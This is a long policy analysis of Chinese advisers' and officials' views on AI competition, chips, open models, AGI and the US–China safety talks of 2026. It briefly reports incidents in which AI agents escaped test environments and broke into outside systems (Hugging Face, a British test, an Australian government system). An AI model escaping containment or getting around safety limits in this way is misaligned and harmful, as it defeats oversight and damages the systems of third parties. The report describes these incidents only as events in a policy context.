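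Interests may explain some of the disagreement. Tang's company needs chips and money, so he has a reason to emphasise the gap. Shen and Dong were writing for foreigners in China Daily and called for cooperation, which is easier to request as an equal. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), from Tsinghua's security studies centre, appeared in the same newspaper and also expressed confidence in Chinese models while appealing for cooperation. But Cai Cuihong, a security scholar at Fudan University, told the Chinese news site Guancha.cn in August 2026 that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones (*The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026)). *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, likewise put American models "a step ahead" but found that the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025.

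### What follows from the chip restrictions

Chinese writers mostly agree that American export controls have hurt China, and that it should respond with its own chips and better engineering. Miao recommends joining many weaker chips into large clusters, so that good networking makes up for each chip's weakness. These clusters need more electricity, which China can supply. He reports that the country added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025.

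Chinese experts disagree about how long the country's weakness in chips will last. Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of Renmin University's School of International Studies, believes badly designed sanctions helped China create its own supply chain. In 2025 he expected a "strategic counterattack" in chips within five years. Wu Jiaqing and Ren Dapeng were less hopeful in an article that year in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. They found weaknesses in the performance, technology and supply chain of Chinese AI chips, along with high costs, long development times and a shortage of skilled people. Their account of the obstacles deserves more weight because they studied chips, whereas Di was writing about strategy in general.

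The restrictions may also have made open models more attractive, because a Chinese company can run and change them without a foreign supplier's permission. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this effect on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by counting "forks", the copies that programmers make of a project to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. The increase was clearest when Washington restricted computing power.

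The study shows that the activity coincided with the events, not that the restrictions caused it. New models released in the same weeks could also have attracted programmers. China's support for open source is older than the chip controls of October 2022. Jin and colleagues trace it to a 2015 industrial strategy and the five-year plan that began in 2021. The controls probably strengthened a policy that already had other purposes, such as helping small companies use AI. Xi endorsed open source in his Shanghai speech of July 2026.

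Chinese commentators also present openness as a moral difference between the two countries. Wang Yuanfeng wrote on 环球网, the website of the Chinese-language Global Times, that Americans see AI data as "new oil" while China sees it as "water". But a company that is behind also has a commercial reason to give its model away, since few customers would pay a high price for the second-best product. If Chinese models took the lead, some of their developers might stop releasing them openly.

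### "Encircling the cities from the countryside"

Di Dongsheng has the most ambitious plan for using open models against the United States. He is in frequent contact with officials at the NDRC, MIIT and the Foreign Ministry. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, borrows Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of building strength in the countryside before attacking the cities. In Di's analogy, American companies hold the cities with their expensive closed models, and the countryside is everyone they serve badly, including foreign developers, poorer countries and ordinary industries.

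In Di's plan, free Chinese models would first keep American companies from gaining a monopoly and bring developers over to China's side. The state would then use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade other countries to adopt Chinese driverless cars, household robots, medical systems and even "military operational systems". Di wants China to take these markets quickly, "even at a loss if necessary". More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he expects whichever country gains data and income from them to improve its AI fastest and win in the long run.

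This plan is not fully consistent. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers pays the developer nothing and need not send back any data. China would gain data and income only if foreigners also bought its cloud services or machines, and governments that worry about spying may accept the free model but refuse those. Di also attributes Chinese strength in algorithms to innate ethnic talent, with no better evidence than photographs of mathematics prizewinners and research teams. His worry that the best Chinese researchers leave for higher American salaries is better founded.

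Beijing has since offered developing countries training and a new AI organisation, which resembles part of Di's plan. But Xi had promised to help them with AI in April 2025, five months before Di's essay, so Di was probably developing an existing policy. If Beijing adopted his more distinctive proposals, diplomatic pressure and sales at a loss, that would be better evidence of his influence.

### Is Beijing racing to artificial general intelligence?

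Di contrasts his strategy with America's, which he compares to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality. He writes that Americans hope for a "singularity", when AI surpasses people in every field and then improves itself at an accelerating rate. He says Chinese companies work more like an experienced craftsman, improving AI for one mine, port or hospital at a time.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, rejects this picture in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that the party-state pursues AGI and wide use of AI together because each helps the other. Applications bring money and political support, and breakthroughs make China independent of foreign technology.

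He starts with the 2017 national plan, which listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research subjects. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from MOST and the education ministry, set up an institute to build machines with core human mental abilities. Its director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had its own three-year plan, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

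This is good evidence that parts of the state pay for AGI research and that at least one large company wants to go beyond AGI. The evidence about the top leadership is weaker. Neither readout of Xi's two Politburo sessions on AI mentions AGI, so Johnson has to infer the goal from Xi's calls for breakthroughs at the frontier. The passages Johnson cites from the State Council's AI+ document of August 2025 concern AI agents, scientific models and industrial reform. He describes these as "applied AGI", but an official could want all of them without expecting AGI to arrive.

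Translation adds to the problem because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI". In June 2024 an industry newspaper, 中国电子报 (2024), wrote that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. The newspaper meant existing chatbots, not a future breakthrough. A provincial contest with the term in its name may therefore be about using today's models in factories.

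Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, takes the opposite view from Johnson. He told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and described an effort covering everything from chips to applications (Chan 2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that Beijing sees AI as "closer to electricity or the automobile" than to a "god-in-a-box". On this view, officials expect large benefits and believe regulation can manage the dangers.

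Yu's article and the CCID survey support this reading, since both focus on applications as a source of advantage for China. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, also described AI as a typical general-purpose technology in the *People's Daily* in February 2025. But his *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Chinese text reproduced by Laoyaoba, also calls AI a strategic high ground in great-power competition. An undated article from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that Fu Ying heads, likewise compares AI to the steam engine and the generator. It raises the question of whether AI yet deserves to be called "strategic", but still concludes that a great power must stay in the leading group. A government can therefore treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and still compete hard to have the best AI.

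Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases, meant partly to protect Chinese chipmakers, are harder to explain if it is racing to build AGI. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would win, would probably give its best laboratories every chip they could use. The limits do not rule out a slower effort to reach AGI with Chinese chips, which would fit Johnson's emphasis on independence.

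The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Johnson shows that Chinese public money supports AGI among other goals, but Chan and Tse are more convincing about the central government's top priorities. China is in a race if "race" means any serious state support for advanced AI, but there is little public evidence of an emergency programme that puts AGI ahead of other economic and security goals.

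| What to watch | Would suggest a state-led race to AGI | Would suggest a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Central documents | AGI defined as human-level AI, with a date and budget | Targets for use by industry and government |
| Computing power | Most of the best chips go to one or two laboratories | Provinces, companies and ministries share them |
| Chip imports | Leading laboratories may buy all they can get | Limits continue while Chinese chips improve |
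| The best Chinese models | The state stops developers from publishing them | Open releases continue |
| An American breakthrough in automated AI research | Emergency funding and staff for laboratories | More effort on applications and regulation |

Some of these observations are ambiguous on their own. A company might close its model to make money, and the state might keep one secret because criminals could misuse it. Several changes at around the same time would be much stronger evidence. A secret programme's budget and staff would be easier to hide than a very large number of chips and the power stations that supply them.

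### Doubts about returns, jobs and demand

Not everyone in the Chinese elite expects AI to make the country richer. Zhou Tianyong was deputy director of the Central Party School's research office until 2010 and now directs a laboratory at the China Society of Economic Reform. He warned on his public social media account on 3 September 2026 that AI could weaken the economy by reducing people's incomes.

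Zhou argues that steam and electricity made it possible to produce far more goods, while AI mainly lets companies produce them with fewer workers, buildings and machines. Because each saving is a loss of income for someone else, he reasons, AI supports growth only if it creates more income than it removes in wages, rents and returns on capital. He doubts that the owners of the technology will share their profits, or that the government, with its debts, pensions and healthcare to pay for, can make up the difference. He would rather the government ease economic restrictions, and let farmers and migrants trade their land and use it to support businesses.

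AI may do less damage to demand than Zhou fears. If it makes goods cheaper, people can buy as much with less money. AI companies also spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity. But household demand in China is already weak, and a family whose income falls still owes the same mortgage. Zhou has long supported market reform, so he had reasons to recommend these measures before AI became important.

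Di Dongsheng is just as pessimistic about jobs. He accepts that when cars replaced coaches, coachmen gave way to drivers, and that cars created many more driving jobs than coaches ever had. But he thinks AI is different because robots will make and repair other robots. He expects work to become a privilege, and governments to pay most to the groups that frighten them most. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, also cites the coachmen, but he expects AI to create new occupations as cars did. He says large-scale job losses have not arrived yet and recommends training and better social security.

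Others question whether the investment will pay off. *Three Warnings from the U.S. AI Dilemma* (Shen, 2026), by a Peking University professor, found that the economic benefits were not yet widespread and that markets had begun to fear a bubble. In May 2026 Xinhua's economic information service listed investment returns among the industry's challenges, along with an unbalanced supply chain and contaminated data. Since a state agency published these doubts, the subject is probably not forbidden.

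It may be safer for Chinese writers to doubt American investment than Chinese investment. The title of Shen's essay presents the problem as American, and Di expects Wall Street's AI bubble to burst before 2031. In her introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, points out that China may have a bubble too, but adds that its economy tolerates waste and falling profits better than America's.

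People who hold these doubts do not necessarily want AI research to slow down. Di fears mass unemployment but still wants China to capture foreign markets as fast as possible. Zhou's objection to relying on technology for growth could lead to less enthusiasm for AI+ or more support for workers. Anyone who predicts that concern about jobs will make Beijing agree to limits on advanced models would need evidence that officials connect the two.

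### Military advice

The party-state says openly that it wants AI in its armed forces. In March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military's delegation to the legislature, said that part of the year's defence spending would go towards "intelligentization", the official word for building AI into weapons and command. Tracking People's Daily also quotes him on the large-scale development of new kinds of combat forces. He was explaining a budget, so his remarks show the direction of policy but not the limits on what AI will be allowed to decide.

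Military academies can publish advice that a civilian institute might equally have written. In 2021 Gao Lei, Liao Xiangke and colleagues, computer scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, examined China's AI chips and basic software for a project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They recommended including these technologies in national planning, spending more on research, sharing open-source platforms and improving training, with goals for 2025 and 2035. Their study shows that military scientists advise on industrial policy through civilian channels, but it gives no guidance on escalation or human control of weapons.

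Civilian security scholars write more freely about war. Cai Cuihong argues that AI increases military power, intensifies competition between great powers, blurs the line between war and peace, and gives non-state groups more influence. Yet she expects shared dangers, connected economies and international communities of engineers to restrain China and the United States, and calls the result "symbiotic competition". This argument is hopeful, because in a crisis the blurred line between war and peace could lead leaders to misread an AI-assisted cyber operation as the start of an attack before economic ties had time to restrain them.

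Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security studies centre told AFP in September 2026 that both governments were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of AI risks. He added that China feared others would use "security" to restrict its technology. An adviser who holds both views could support talks on avoiding accidents and still oppose inspections or limits on computing power. Di favours exporting military systems to win markets, and his essay sets no conditions on how buyers use them.

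The clearest public commitment on human control came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not settle how independently a drone may act, or how far a commander may rely on AI to identify a target. In July 2026 Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but he was speaking at a civilian conference, so his statement is weak evidence of the military's rules.

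Military advice is harder to observe than advice on regulation because it goes to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and much of it is secret. The CAC publishes draft rules for chatbots, but the military does not do the same for autonomous weapons. When an officer warns in public that AI could start a war by accident, outsiders can tell that the military allows the subject to be discussed, but not whether commanders have changed a weapon, an exercise or a plan because of it.

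## How did Beijing respond to the AI incidents and slowdown proposals of 2026?

Much of Beijing's response to the AI alarms of 2026 was public, although China's military keeps most of its AI advice secret. Between May and December, Chinese officials agreed to talk to Washington about AI risks, repeated that people must stay in control of AI, and rejected American proposals to slow AI development. Chinese scholars had usually described the dangers before officials did. But the scientist Zeng Yi suggested in January that developers slow down a little, and no official is known to have taken up the idea.

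### May and June: an agreement to talk

During President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China and the United States agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. They had held a first round of such talks in Geneva two years earlier. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

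Chinese scholars had already been discussing that danger with foreigners. In February, Tsinghua's security studies centre talked about it in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. In March the Tsinghua centre published a report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), with a last chapter on whether China and the United States could curb misuse of AI by non-state actors. In April Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua scientist, met Western colleagues in London. They warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of states' cyberattack methods within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院.

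The scholars raised the subject one to three months before the summit and may have helped to put it on the agenda. But American experts took part in the same meetings, and new models that were good at hacking gave both governments a reason to worry even without advice.

Opinions differed on what the talks would achieve. Scholars at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less certain that the new channels would achieve much.

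In June, Premier Li Qiang told an international business audience in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were becoming more prominent. He expected serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The following month in Shanghai, Xi called for permanent human control of AI. Li spoke before the year's most widely reported incident, so the leadership's concern began before it.

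### The incidents and the cyberspace regulator

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the more restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese developers could therefore cite the incident as an argument for open models as well as for stricter control. Several similar cases became public over the summer, at least one of them involving a Chinese model. CNA reported that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the barriers around a British government test in August.

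On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance towards advanced models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. This description closely matches what had happened in July. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that such incidents had acted as "warning shots" and moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology fund, thought the effect of unsupervised agents on cybersecurity would rank very high among the government's concerns.

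The incidents probably added urgency to work that had already begun, since the policy on AI agents came out in May, two months before the break-in. It is unclear whether work on the mandatory standard for agents began before or after July.

A third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework also came out that month, during the national cybersecurity week that opened on 14 September, according to Guangming Online's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026). The first two versions had also come out in September, in 2024 and 2025, so the date fits the drafters' usual schedule and doesn't show that the third version was a response to the incidents. Changes in the text would be better evidence of that.

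Other new rules dealt with more ordinary harms. Measures on AI services that imitate people, for example, took effect on 15 July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from a state engineering centre for industrial security.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the state-run magazine *China Cyberspace* that listed six risks from AI. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the financial site JRJ, reproduced long passages of it.

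Chen put political security first. He wrote that hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated troll armies to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and that this would directly threaten China's political system and ideology.

He next turned to hacking, citing two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI is used for both attack and defence. He warned that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in large numbers and link them into complete attacks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

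Chen also accused foreign spies of using AI to collect Chinese data, and complained that careless Chinese users were typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. He accused unnamed countries of using export controls, technical standards and closed products to hold others back. The last two risks he listed were that AI was developing faster than law and ethics, and that it was changing warfare, as in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

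None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping human control by itself, although Wang had warned of this twelve days earlier. Chen mostly saw AI as a weapon that China's enemies could use, whereas Yao and Zeng also fear what a very advanced system might do without an enemy directing it. But the minister and the scientists largely agreed about cyberattacks. The London statement in April had also warned about threats to critical infrastructure, though it dealt mainly with criminals and other non-state groups.

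Chen called for firmer Party leadership, a supervision platform with early warning, regular safety guidance for companies, better laws and deeper international cooperation, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). He also wanted more research on AI's basic principles and on core technologies such as chips, development frameworks and application software. Although he was the minister most alarmed by American models, he wanted China to develop AI faster because he regarded dependence on foreigners as a danger in itself.

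World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* called the article Beijing's most senior and most detailed statement on AI security up to then. It may well have been the most detailed by a leading official, but it was not the most senior, since Li Qiang and Xi, who both outrank Chen, had spoken in June and July. Henry Gao, the law professor who expects Beijing to treat AI safety as a matter of rivalry, read the article as setting a red line for the coming summit. The summit did not test his view, because an incident channel does not require China to give up political security or control of its data.

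### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

The day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Chen had presumably finished his article by then and was not replying to Amodei, but three Chinese responses to the essay followed within two days.

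On 13 September a Global Times commentary accused Amodei of using a "Cold War playbook" against China. Its author argued that he wanted to widen the American lead by holding back Chinese development, and only then negotiate a conditional slowdown with Beijing, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. On 14 September China Daily's editorial writers called Altman and Musk's support for the plan a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. They compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before deciding whom to invite.

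The Foreign Ministry was more careful. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He called on everyone to promote open development for good purposes. He did not directly address the proposal to slow down, so Beijing could discuss the pace of development later without contradicting him.

The newspapers had some grounds for their complaint. Amodei described China as the autocratic state with by far the most advanced AI. According to Mint, he has argued that democracies should stay ahead of China, and has backed chip export limits and other measures to widen the American lead. China Daily's charge that the plan excluded China was less fair, because one of Amodei's three proposals was global coordination, in which democracies would try to work with authoritarian governments while taking seriously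 the difficulty of checking compliance.

These reactions show that Beijing rejected a slowdown on terms that would have left China behind. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer to slow AI development equally in both countries, because neither government had made one; Trump also opposed a slowdown.

Beijing has sometimes accepted delay for its own reasons. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. That delayed public release, which is different from slowing the research that produces stronger models. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not, and relies on state standards, security assessments and outside testing.

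### The Washington summit

A week after the exchange over Amodei's essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI. Bessent said on 21 September that they had agreed on a mechanism called the US–China AI Dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of problems.

In his welcome speech at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). Trump had written earlier that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Trump was right that Xi had not publicly asked for slower development, but Xi's repeated calls for human control, laws and warning systems went further than leaving AI as it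 was.

On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he did not want to share much with China because America was at least a year ahead.

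Li Yan then explained the Chinese position in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. She heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. She said China and the United States were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will stop alone because each fears losing its position in computing, military AI or industrial standards. She quoted Foreign Minister Wang Yi's advice to fit the brakes before setting out, but argued that one country's brakes could not make everyone safe. She wanted the two governments to warn each other of incidents and to draw red lines around high-risk behaviour.

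Li also wrote that the world was watching whether they could jointly control the pace of development. That was about as close as any Chinese official adviser came to Amodei's idea in public that autumn, and she published it about two weeks after state newspapers attacked him. But she wrote it for a Hong Kong website and did not say what a joint pace would require of Chinese companies.

It is unclear whether the incident channel works. In *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme shown by the state broadcaster CCTV in early October, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society in New York, said he understood that the channel was already running. Two months later, according to the Free Press Journal, the South China Morning Post called the status of both the channel and the dialogue unclear. Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the US think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend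 on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Neither government had disclosed either by early December.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

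China published a readout of the meeting. The White House had not published one by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the American account comes mostly from Trump's remarks to journalists. Xi's words below come from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Trump's remarks to NBC come from 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

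| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Xi asked both sides to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump said both leaders agreed that at least minimal limits would be good |
| What the limits are | None reported | Trump said they had not discussed definitions |
| Cooperation | Both sides promised more of it on AI | Bessent had expected an exchange of testing methods; no result announced |
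| Chips | Absent from the readout | Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale in China in two or three years |

The two accounts could describe the same conversation. "Limits" may be Trump's word for what Xi calls human control, or Trump may have heard more agreement than there was. Either way, Trump's position had moved more than Xi's. Trump refused new guardrails in September but welcomed some in November. Xi used almost the same sentence about human control in July, September and November.

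Xi repeated it three days after Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But Beijing did not publicly make cooperation on AI safety depend on chips, at least that week.

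Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, although a dialogue was planned for November. Officials may have met privately or postponed the talks. A few days before the summit, *Qiushi* had warned that AI could threaten human survival, but the summit readout contains nothing as strong.

### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December

Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Two days later, several of China's most senior advisers discussed the subject at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua had organised with universities there and in Singapore.

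Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, told the forum that "development is paramount". He wanted regulators to make systems trustworthy rather than restrain progress because of any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on AI that could exceed its original design limits or rewrite its own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute that studies the country's AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests, presumably meaning Amodei and Altman. He called AI an engineered system, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also asked for mandatory incident reporting. On the channel with Washington, he said the two sides must first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they have to report.

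Gong's comparison supports stricter rules than his remarks about the market suggest. Regulators, not the market, decide when a new airliner may carry passengers. The manufacturer has to show that it is safe, and regulators ground an aircraft model after unexplained crashes. If China treated advanced AI the same way, regulators could order a developer to stop based on safety evidence.

Xue Lan, who chaired the session, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. According to DonanımHaber, he did not conclude that development should slow down.

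Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's proposal to restrict only the systems that could exceed their limits, because a regulator cannot identify those systems if their own developers cannot. The regulator would have to restrict a wider group of models as a precaution, or wait until one misbehaves. Gao could answer that tests will improve, and that it makes no sense to hold back hospital software because of a few experimental systems. Amodei's proposed speed limit also targets a particular kind of research, so he and Gao may disagree less than the headlines implied. An important remaining difference is that Amodei would slow down work in which a model helps to design a stronger successor, even if the model follows the goals people gave it, while Gao might allow it.

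Gao also runs a state laboratory that works on AI, which could lose money and standing if development slowed. Amodei has a commercial interest, because rules that preserve the current ranking would benefit a leading company, but neither man's interest shows that he is wrong.

Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), covered the organisers' speeches on law, education and cooperation but left out the argument over speed, so readers of state media could easily have missed it.

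### Where the three groups agreed

| Question | Scientists and policy scholars | Security and cyberspace officials | State media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | Yes, including loss of control | Yes. Chen stressed foreign enemies; Wang also warned of models that escape tests | Yes, but American companies exploit it |
| Should development slow? | Zeng said a little; Gao and Gong opposed a general slowdown | No request to slow down; Chen wanted more research on core technology | No, they saw the American proposals as containment |
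| Should China cooperate? | Yes, with shared definitions and incident reports | Chen said yes, with political security first | Yes, if China helps to write the rules |

All three groups treated the risk as real. Even the Global Times commentary against Amodei warned that excluding China would raise the danger of losing control of AI. CCTV's October programme described an OpenAI agent that had entered an Australian government system without permission, and compared the threat from AI to that of nuclear weapons. The Global Times article *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (November 2026) quoted He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wanted developers to build safety into AI from the start. State media mostly gave American examples, which let them report the danger without criticising a Chinese company.

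The scientists were the only group to disagree publicly among themselves about how fast AI should develop. Zeng's request to slow down appeared in the *People's Daily* eight months before Amodei's essay, so Chinese readers had seen the idea from one of their own scientists before state newspapers condemned it as an American plot. Beijing acted in line with the view Gao and Gong expressed in December, but they spoke after it had made its position clear and may have been defending that position.

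The scholars were better at anticipating the subjects of cooperation. Tsinghua's scholars wrote about criminals and terrorists before the May summit, and Yao's group warned of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure five months before Chen did. Chinese scientists had also been calling for emergency preparedness since 2024. But Washington proposed the notification mechanism, according to Bessent, and Gong's advice on how to define an accident came more than two months after the agreement.

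## How should a forecaster use what Chinese advisers say?

Chinese scholars anticipated several of the subjects that Beijing and Washington discussed in 2026. But they disagreed about whether AI development should slow down, so a forecaster could have quoted one of them to support almost any prediction. It helps to decide first what to predict, because expert opinion is a good guide to the words officials will use about AI, a fair guide to the details of domestic rules, and a poor guide to how Beijing will treat other states.

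A forecaster could also start from Xi's priorities, from what each ministry stands to gain or lose, or from what the United States has just done. Each works better than expert opinion on some questions and fails on others.

### Official vocabulary

Experts' views are most useful for predicting how officials will describe AI. Xue Lan's committee wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control, and Xi said nearly the same thing in July 2026. Officials who face a new danger need words for it, and no ministry loses money or authority by borrowing a scholar's phrase. Once Xi adopts a phrase, his own habits are a better guide than the experts' views. He used almost the same sentence about human control in July, September and November 2026, so he will probably use it again.

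A forecaster can correctly predict the language Beijing will use and still be wrong about the policy. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and MOST proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including the source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Yao and Zeng had used similar language for years, but their warnings gave little reason to expect export controls.

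The proposal also didn't respond to any obvious American move, since it came three weeks after a friendly summit in Washington and a month before the next US chip rule. The Commerce Ministry's interests explain it better. The ministry has regularly added to its list of controlled technologies since 2001, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list as technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Di Dongsheng and other advocates of open models could at least have predicted one detail, that the draft would not cover open-source technology that is already public.

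### Domestic rules

For domestic rules, a forecaster should start by listing the bodies that have to agree to them. The chatbot rules needed agreement from only a handful, but a national AI law needs it from many more.

In May 2026 the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, named comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The preface to the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also promised to speed up AI legislation. But the plan, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature that year, each with the ministry or agency responsible for drafting it, and none is an AI law. The list was a better guide than the preface, because there was still no AI law by November.

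Expert proposals deserve more weight once a ministry has started drafting, especially if they solve a technical problem that its own staff cannot. Xi's priorities set the direction of policy, but many different rules would satisfy them, so they are not enough to predict a specific rule. Ministries' interests are a poor guide when the leadership changes its instructions, as it did before the crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and again after ChatGPT's release.

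### Actions towards other states

Expert opinion deserves the least weight on foreign policy, although scholars can help to predict what governments will talk about. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. China's Foreign Ministry called this "typical economic coercion" the next day (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

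Xi met Trump on 19 November as planned. Five days later, China extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. These minerals are used in products from chips to military equipment. Someone who expected Beijing to answer every American move in kind would have wrongly predicted quick retaliation.

Xi's priorities explain this restraint better. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, he has reason to keep relations stable before a Party congress in 2027, where most observers expect him to win a fourth term. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) also described a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Beijing kept to its side for the time being, though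 it accused Washington of breaking the leaders' agreement.

Promises at summits are also weak evidence of future action. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Xinhua reported only Xi's usual sentence about human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A joint text or a changed military rule would be much better evidence.

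Sheehan expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic, and thinks neither government is likely to act just because the other has promised to. If he is right, the timing of Chinese safety rules will depend mostly on China's own drafting schedules, even when a summit is near.

### How long do ideas take to become policy?

The cases with usable dates show no typical delay between an expert's proposal and an official text.

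| Idea | Early public version | First official result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Liu Deliang, 2016 | CAC draft, August 2021 | About five years |
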